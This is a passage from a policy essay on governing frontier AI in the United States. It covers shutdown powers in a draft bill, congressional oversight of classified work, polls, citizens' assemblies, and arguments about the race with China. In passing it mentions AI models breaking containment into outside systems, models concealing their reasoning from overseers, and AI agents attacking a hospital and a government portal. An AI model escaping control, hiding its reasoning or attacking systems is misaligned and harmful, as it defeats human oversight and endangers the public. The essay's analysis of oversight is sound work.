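Critics also attacked the limits on orders to halt a model. Wiblin says an order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case in court again to renew it. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock acknowledges that someone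 who distrusts the current executive could reasonably want weaker shutdown powers, and he credits the draft with better rules on auditors' access to information.

Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face attack shows the danger threshold is too high, since the attack caused nothing like 50 deaths. That is a fair objection to the blocking power, but it applies less to the reporting rules because, according to Cimino, the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

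### Legislators with clearances

If the government classifies frontier AI work, public reports and state regulators will be able to cover much less of it, and oversight will depend on a few legislators with access to classified information. Congress has used committees of such legislators to oversee intelligence since the 1970s, with mixed results.

The Senate intelligence committee's inquiry into the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects is one of the better examples of holding a secretive organization to account. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records over several years and found that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how well its brutal methods worked. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The CIA fought over redactions and improperly searched computers used by the committee's staff, and the full report is still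 classified. The inquiry succeeded because the committee had documents, expert staff and members willing to argue for publication, but it came years after the interrogations had ended.

Briefing legislators without their staff or documents works badly. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about its warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult anyone. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in case he later had to prove he had objected. A legislator briefed alone on an AI model that conceals its reasoning would be in the same position, and would also face Deeks's double black box.

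Legislators who understand a secret may be unable to act on it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't reveal why. Edward Snowden leaked the phone-records programme that June. Members of the intelligence committees had known about it for years, but Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, after the public had learned of it.

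For now, AI developers are easier to oversee than intelligence agencies in one respect, because most of what they know is commercially confidential, not classified, and an ordinary committee can subpoena it and question witnesses in public. On 30 September 2026, METR's president testified at an open Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Their committees could then subpoena companies that have so far chosen what to reveal.

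To oversee work that becomes classified, a committee would need its own AI specialists with security clearances and a right to speak to evaluators without the agency or the company present. It would also need a way to publish its conclusions when the evidence has to stay secret. The Senate has had a procedure since 1976 for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but it has rarely, if ever, been willing to use it.

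## What say does the public have?

Legislators with security clearances oversee secret work on the public's behalf, but people may also want a say themselves. A government can tell people about a decision, ask for their views before making it, or let them make it. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein called informing and consulting people "tokenism" if nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. That is a little harsh, because consultation can change officials' minds, but officials who aren't persuaded can ignore it.

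| Practice | What people get | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk summaries | Information | Question the developer |
| Legislative hearings | Information, and a voice for the few who testify | Vote on the outcome |
| Public comment | Consultation | Make officials follow their advice |
| Citizens' assemblies | Consultation in depth, for a few people chosen by lottery | Usually, oblige anyone to act |
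| Company consultations | Consultation, mostly about how models behave | Stop the company from training a model |
| Elections | Power to replace the people who decide | Settle a single issue |

Treating AI as a security matter directly reduces public consultation. American agencies normally have to invite comments before they make a rule, and respond to the important ones. But the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and export controls have a separate exemption. The Commerce Department could therefore order Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 without consulting the public. More than 10,000 people and organisations commented on the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025, but the plan wasn't a rule, so officials had no duty to respond. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force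 is due to contact consumers and religious organisations but has no obligation to follow their advice.

In 2023 Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained an experimental model on the results and later adopted one principle, about respect for disability rights, for its own models. The participants had no say in whether the company should train more capable models.

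Elections give people power, but voters have to choose between candidates who differ on many other issues. Residents have a more direct say over data centres, because local officials can often refuse them permission. In a Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026). Residents may therefore have more influence over where a company trains its models than over what it trains. The Star also reported that AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

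### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Other polls got similar results with different wording. The share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Fox News poll about the use of AI rather than its development, 6 in 10 registered voters said it was moving too quickly.

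Questions about China are more sensitive to wording. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults surveyed in March and April 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. The difference is mostly in how the two organisations group the answers. About 45% of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%, and Pew's total rises to 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included.

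RAND wrote that its survey found "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a competition the United States must win. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, the same researchers (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) drew a different lesson from another question in the survey, which asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but among people who named an institution, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. The two findings are compatible, since someone can want their country to lead and still not trust its government to run the technology alone.

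Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that, when made to choose, most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. In an earlier Change Research survey, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked 1,040 Americans in June 2024 how their country should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, and 23% wanted to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. In the same poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. However, the description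 of the careful approach mentioned keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would oppose.

None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept limits on American developers in return for limits on Chinese ones. They also didn't mention anything respondents might personally lose through regulation. David Byler, a pollster at Noble Predictive Insights, says that someone with an ordinary job doesn't expect to lose anything if the government regulates AI, according to Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). Support for regulation might fall if a question mentioned that it could delay a medical treatment or weaken the army.

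Americans are divided over who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party on AI.

### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

The closest test is an old one. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. Everybody first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

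- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who favoured one policy were hardly less likely to favour the other.

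Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but doesn't make clear what that is a percentage of. The article urging the country to stay ahead did little to change the answers to either question. With three articles and two questions, the experiment had six chances to find an effect, so a single one could be a fluke. Musk's name might also have mattered more than the warning. More seriously, even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how race language affects people who haven't heard it.

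*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* (2025) reports an experiment in which reminding Chinese internet users of the rivalry over technology made them more willing to share their data. That suggests security language can make people give up some protection, though sharing data is very different from supporting an arms race. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI's harms on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and human extinction the least, but the study did not compare messages about rivalry with messages about cooperation.

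A good experiment would give some people a security framing, others a warning about a shared danger, and others no framing, then ask them all about the same specific agreement with China. Until someone runs one, comparing polls suggests that most Americans favor both AI safety and a US lead in AI when asked about each separately, and choose safety when they have to pick one. This evidence doesn't show that voters demand a race, or that they would accept second place to avoid one.

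### A citizens' panel at the Bletchley summit

Polls record what people think before they have spent much time on a subject. The organizers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, adjust the selection to reflect the wider population, and give members time to hear experts and discuss the evidence before they make recommendations.

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised a small version during the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its People's Panel on AI had 11 members, selected by lottery to reflect England's population. They spent several days at public events alongside the summit and questioned specialists. They recommended a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as governments and companies, a British system that gives citizens a central role in decisions, and training for people whose work AI would change.

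No government had promised to act on the panel's recommendations. No such global body exists, and Britain has no system like the one the panel described. The panel's eleven members were also too few to represent a country, so ministers had an easy reason to ignore them.

A citizens' assembly can have more influence when parliament commits beforehand to considering its report, as Ireland's did. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 people and a judge recommended legalising abortion in a wide range of circumstances. Parliament then put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove it. A government that wanted an assembly's help in setting limits on AI could make the same commitment and publicly explain its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

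### Should everyone at risk have a say?

The main argument for wider involvement is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Even a surgeon with excellent judgement needs the patient's consent, because the patient will suffer if the operation goes wrong. Political philosophers call a similar idea the all-affected principle. It can't require everyone's consent, because then any one of eight billion people could stop any project. Stopping a project can also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a new drug. The principle is therefore more plausible as a right to be heard than as a right to veto.

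People with more influence may also weigh the risks differently. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in their aim, who would write the rules, and whether they would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly.

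Almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside both the United States and China. They can't vote for the American president or for members of Congress, and Chinese citizens can't vote their own leaders out. Consulting the rest of the world might well change the answer. In the survey, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, whereas Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. (The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so support for an international limit on training could be different.)

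Foreign governments can speak for their citizens at the UN, but many of those governments aren't elected. People could also be represented by a global assembly, like the one organised before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, and recruited one person from each. The members presented a declaration at the summit, but no government had to follow it. A similar assembly on AI could report to the UN's Global Dialogue. It would give people outside the two leading countries a voice, but the American government has rejected global governance of AI, so the assembly would probably have no more power than the climate one did.

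### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Many disputes about frontier AI combine a technical question with a choice about how much risk to accept. Some people object that the public doesn't understand AI well enough to make decisions about it. That is a good objection to letting voters judge a safety test, but it applies less to the choice about risk.

| Technical question | Choice about acceptable risk |
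|---|---|
| How likely is this model to escape its developer's control? | What likelihood would be too high? |
| How far behind are Chinese developers? | How much of the lead should the country give up for more testing? |
| Could inspectors detect a secret training run? | How much chance of cheating should a government accept? |
| How much sooner could AI produce new medicines? | How much danger is worth accepting to get them sooner? |

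Suppose experts agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would bring a cancer treatment five years sooner. A cancer patient and a healthy 20-year-old could accept both estimates and still disagree about whether to train the model, and knowing more about machine learning wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The two kinds of question are connected, because people need roughly accurate facts to make a sensible choice. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although most estimates put the United States about half a year ahead. Someone who wrongly believes China is ahead might reject a slowdown they would otherwise support. An assembly, unlike a poll, can correct such mistakes before its members decide.

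Experts can also miss things that other people know. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. Scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it did in clay soils, but the hills were mostly acidic peat. Hospital staff or network engineers might similarly know how an AI safeguard would fail in their own workplace.

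A second objection is that AI moves too fast for public debate. This is true in emergencies, since nobody can hold a vote while a swarm of agents is attacking a hospital. But the public can help decide in advance when a developer must stop and who can order it to. The Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion over about five months, so a similar one on AI could report within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei thought might pass before a far more dangerous swarm appeared. Companies also partly choose the pace, which most Americans say is too fast, so they have a weak case for excluding the public for lack of time.

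Secrecy is the hardest objection to giving the public a say. A citizens' assembly could hear from reviewers with security clearances about what a model can do without seeing the dangerous details, but its members would have to trust those reviewers. Requiring members to get clearances would exclude some people and make the assembly less representative. Many choices don't depend on classified facts, though. People can debate whether their government should ever use AI to disable another country's nuclear weapons without knowing whether it can. But they can't object to a programme they have never heard of, so a government that wanted their consent would at least have to disclose what kinds of capability it was trying to build.

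## How are the security and cooperation arguments used in policy debate?

People who want Congress or the public to back an AI policy often begin by talking about China. They mostly agree that the United States is competing with it, but they recommend very different policies, some of which conflict. Arguments about competition and appeals for cooperation can both serve the company or government that makes them, so both deserve scrutiny.

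### One premise, five policies

President Trump cites the competition to argue for lighter regulation. His executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, states that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies can win only if they are free from "cumbersome regulation". It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

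Anthropic's head of national security wants stricter export controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools for making them are the most important factor the United States can control (Chhabra, 2025). He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of those chips, also wants American technology to win, but in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" because they had spurred on Chinese chipmakers.

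Republicans on two House committees use the same premise to argue for government support. Their November 2026 report examines why American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models and recommends that the government help build up American ones. Uren (2026) backs that recommendation in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In August, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models and thinks the bigger danger is that American developers will lose on price.

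In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to tighten the protection of frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries while speeding up military and intelligence use of AI, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, instead want a negotiated slowdown, with the United States pressuring China to negotiate.

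Competition with China doesn't establish any of these policies by itself. Each needs a further claim, which speakers often leave out.

| Policy | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Lighter regulation | The rules would cost American developers a significant part of their lead and prevent too little harm to justify that |
| Export controls | China can't soon replace American chips |
| State aid for open models | Companies wouldn't build good ones without help, and Chinese developers wouldn't gain too much by downloading them |
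| Tighter security | Theft contributes a lot to China's progress, and protection won't slow American research much |
| Negotiated slowdown | China would accept a deal, and each side could check the other |

Companies also use the premise for narrower aims. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted works without permission. The worry may have been sincere, but OpenAI would also save a lot of money by not having to pay for licences.

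### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord. He said it would coordinate the government's work to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump therefore set the Force's goal before it began to study the risks.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, not an AI researcher, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four have law degrees.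 Vice President Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and outside participants include David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

Most public information about the charter comes from the press. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will recommend ways to improve the federal response to incidents using existing government powers. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes considering a legal duty for developers to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Creating that duty would probably require an act of Congress.

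The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, though the administration can extend the work or pass it to an agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

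Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He oversees the agencies that assess China's progress and chairs the group that will recommend domestic AI policy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed separating such roles to avoid exaggerating the threat. Clayton may not want to exaggerate it, but if his recommendations are based on classified assessments, the consumer and religious groups that the Force consults won't be able to challenge them.

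A security framing also affects which agencies officials think to involve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum on AI security, is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA and FBI. The list omits the secretaries of health and labour, as well as the commerce secretary, whose department runs both the chip controls and the American AI testing institute. A department can take part without being listed, and a security memorandum naturally goes to security officials. But those officials may give less attention to how AI affects hospitals or jobs, because they know less about these than about spies and weapons.

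This doesn't necessarily mean weaker rules. The most forceful American action against a frontier model so far, the Fable 5 order, was a security measure, and the Force may still recommend compulsory incident reports. Clayton has also pointed to the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve examines large banks continuously and can penalise them, so if he copied it closely, developers would face much stricter oversight than under the voluntary accord. However, security agencies are used to receiving information in confidence, so the public would probably learn less under a regime they designed.

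### Six claims that China is catching up

Qian uses the term "but China" bundle for six arguments that cite China's progress to oppose American regulation. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data). The others concern commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely people and businesses adopt AI.

People cite well-known researchers who have returned to China, such as the founder of Moonshot, as evidence that the United States is losing AI talent. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese companies also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. This is good evidence against a brain drain to China, but weaker evidence about the researchers China trains at home, whom Chhabra considers one of the country's main strengths.

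China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. This objection is weak if China has spare power, and Chhabra told the Senate that China keeps at least twice the generating capacity it needs. He said it added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which don't run all the time. Qian's better point is that electricity can't replace missing chips. Chhabra thinks so too, since he says chips are the only major input in which China meaningfully lags.

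Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese platforms rarely share data with each other, which weakens the claim that surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese developers data that others lack. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026. The training that follows pre-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is much less developed.

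The remaining three claims are better supported, but they are about a different competition. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. This shows that Chinese models are popular, cheap and easy to modify, but not that they are close to the frontier, because many customers don't need the best model.

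Someone who worries about China's overall power could answer that this is why the American lead matters. Chhabra notes that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. If better models offset those strengths, America would lose more by giving up part of its lead than benchmark scores show. This is a reason to be careful about a slowdown that lasts for years, but it is much less convincing against a delay of a few months, which wouldn't give China's factories much better AI.

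### When would the lead be large enough?

Qian thinks the obstacle to regulation is largely psychological. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 shocked many Americans, and she argues that they have since mistaken Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Her evidence about people's motives is weaker than her evidence about China, since part of it comes from conversations on a trip to Washington. But Chhabra's request for a lead as large as possible supports her fear, because no lead could ever satisfy it.

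The best reply is that nobody knows in advance how long safety work will take, so a country should build up a lead before it needs the time. The measures that would extend the lead seem to be working. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap from 3–6 months to as many as 9. A slowdown by American developers would be safer after the government closed the loopholes, because Chinese developers could otherwise use the time to catch up.

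That reply supports closing loopholes quickly, but it can't justify waiting indefinitely, especially if ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is right that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. People who want a bigger lead first could answer Qian by saying how big it should be and what limits they would accept once the country reached it. Anthropic has partly done this by setting a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. An official who won't say how big a lead is enough is in effect opposing regulation altogether, and should defend that position openly.

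### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by shutting down careful debate and making a real race more likely. A real race would raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and its winner might hold dangerous power.

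Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after American companies and officials had begun to describe a race to superintelligence. He found little evidence that China's leaders were trying to win such a race and warned that American rhetoric and policy could push them into it. Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards it. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in key technologies. Chhabra takes this as a sign that China is mobilising to overtake the United States, but Xi could want to catch up in chips and software without wanting to be first to superintelligence.

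The timing of China's efforts doesn't fit very well with the claim that talk of a race created the race. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its national AI plan in 2017, before most of the American rhetoric. Its push for domestic AI chips did intensify after the export controls of 2022, but those controls had material effects, so the change is little evidence of the effect of rhetoric alone. American companies also compete with each other for customers and staff, and would keep doing so even if nobody mentioned China.

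The missile gap is better evidence for the critics, because a false boast and false estimates helped speed up an American build-up, but both countries already had missile programmes. In GovAI's 2018 experiment, an article urging Americans to stay ahead of China barely changed its readers' views, though leaders may respond differently from the public.

Race talk can probably intensify an existing rivalry, but there isn't good evidence that it can start one. Intensifying a rivalry is still harmful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as enmity rises, even if nobody's capabilities have changed. Race talk also gives officials an easy reason to reject a deal, since they can say the other side would never accept one and never test whether that is true.

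### Who gains from rules for everyone?

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can gain from rules because the cost of compliance doesn't grow in proportion to revenue. A safety team that costs $5 million a year would use about 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

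The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the California law that Anthropic had just supported. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as Amodei pointed out in reply, so they mostly bind Anthropic and its largest competitors. Capture would be a bigger worry if a law made every developer hire approved evaluators or wait for a licence.

Anthropic stands to gain more obviously from its proposals, because restrictions on chips and distillation hold back Chinese developers that sell much cheaper models. But Sacks is a venture capitalist, and light regulation tends to suit the startups that such investors fund. These interests don't determine whether either side's argument is right, but they are a reason to ask for independent evidence.

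OpenAI has since proposed rules for all developers. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman acknowledged that this is "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

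Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit, but suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity mainly reflects pre-training, and later training can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. A limit would therefore depend heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki did not specify. Competitors who agree to hold back products might also break antitrust law unless the government approves.

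A common limit on capability would stop OpenAI from pulling ahead, but it would also stop a rival from taking its customers with a much better model. Companies would then compete more on price and distribution, where OpenAI's many users would help it. Brockman, who signed the statement, is also among the executives whose money has gone to campaigns for light regulation. He can consistently favour one shared standard and oppose many state laws, but it isn't yet clear whether he would support a standard that a government could enforce.

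Chinese official media have attacked appeals for restraint as self-interested. China Daily, for example, called Amodei's proposal to pace AI a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also describes a newer Chinese argument, that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. This argument also serves Beijing's interests, because Chinese developers are short of computing power and distillation reduces how much they need.

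Governments can use shared institutions to gain access and influence. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed a year earlier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The organisation's members may get help with AI, and China gets a channel for spreading its open-weight models. Japan's Rakuten and Singapore's national Sea-Lion project have already built on Chinese models. The article warns that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it. China could withhold the next version of a model, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

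Proposals for shared control can also preserve a lead or buy time. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only after controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspections later. Each country proposed the order that suited it. An American offer to limit AI while keeping the chip controls would look similarly self-serving to Beijing, as would a Chinese demand for chips before inspections to Washington.

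### Four checks for any such argument

A reader can test these arguments by asking what the speaker claims about the rival, what evidence is public, which policy follows, and who would gain from it. The table applies these questions to two examples. Clayton states that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries". OpenAI argues that with shared standards, developers could make progress without putting the more cautious ones "at a competitive disadvantage".

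| Check | Clayton | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the rival | Adversaries would be more dangerous if they got ahead | Less cautious developers will overtake cautious ones |
| Public evidence | Good evidence of Chinese hacking, but most estimates put China behind. "Unidentified" risks are impossible to check | Other developers kept training when Anthropic delayed its next model, though none has clearly overtaken it as a result |
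| Policy that follows | Almost any policy that protects the lead, from chip controls to lighter rules | A common limit, if somebody can measure and enforce it |
| Who gains | American developers, which would keep managing their own risks, and the security agencies | The public, if the limit prevents a disaster, and established companies that already have many customers |

Clayton could strengthen his argument by publishing an unclassified estimate of how far ahead the United States is and explaining which risks that lead reduces. The American lead did not protect Australia's Medicare portal from an American company's agent. OpenAI could name a first limit and say who would have the power to stop any developer, including OpenAI, from crossing it.
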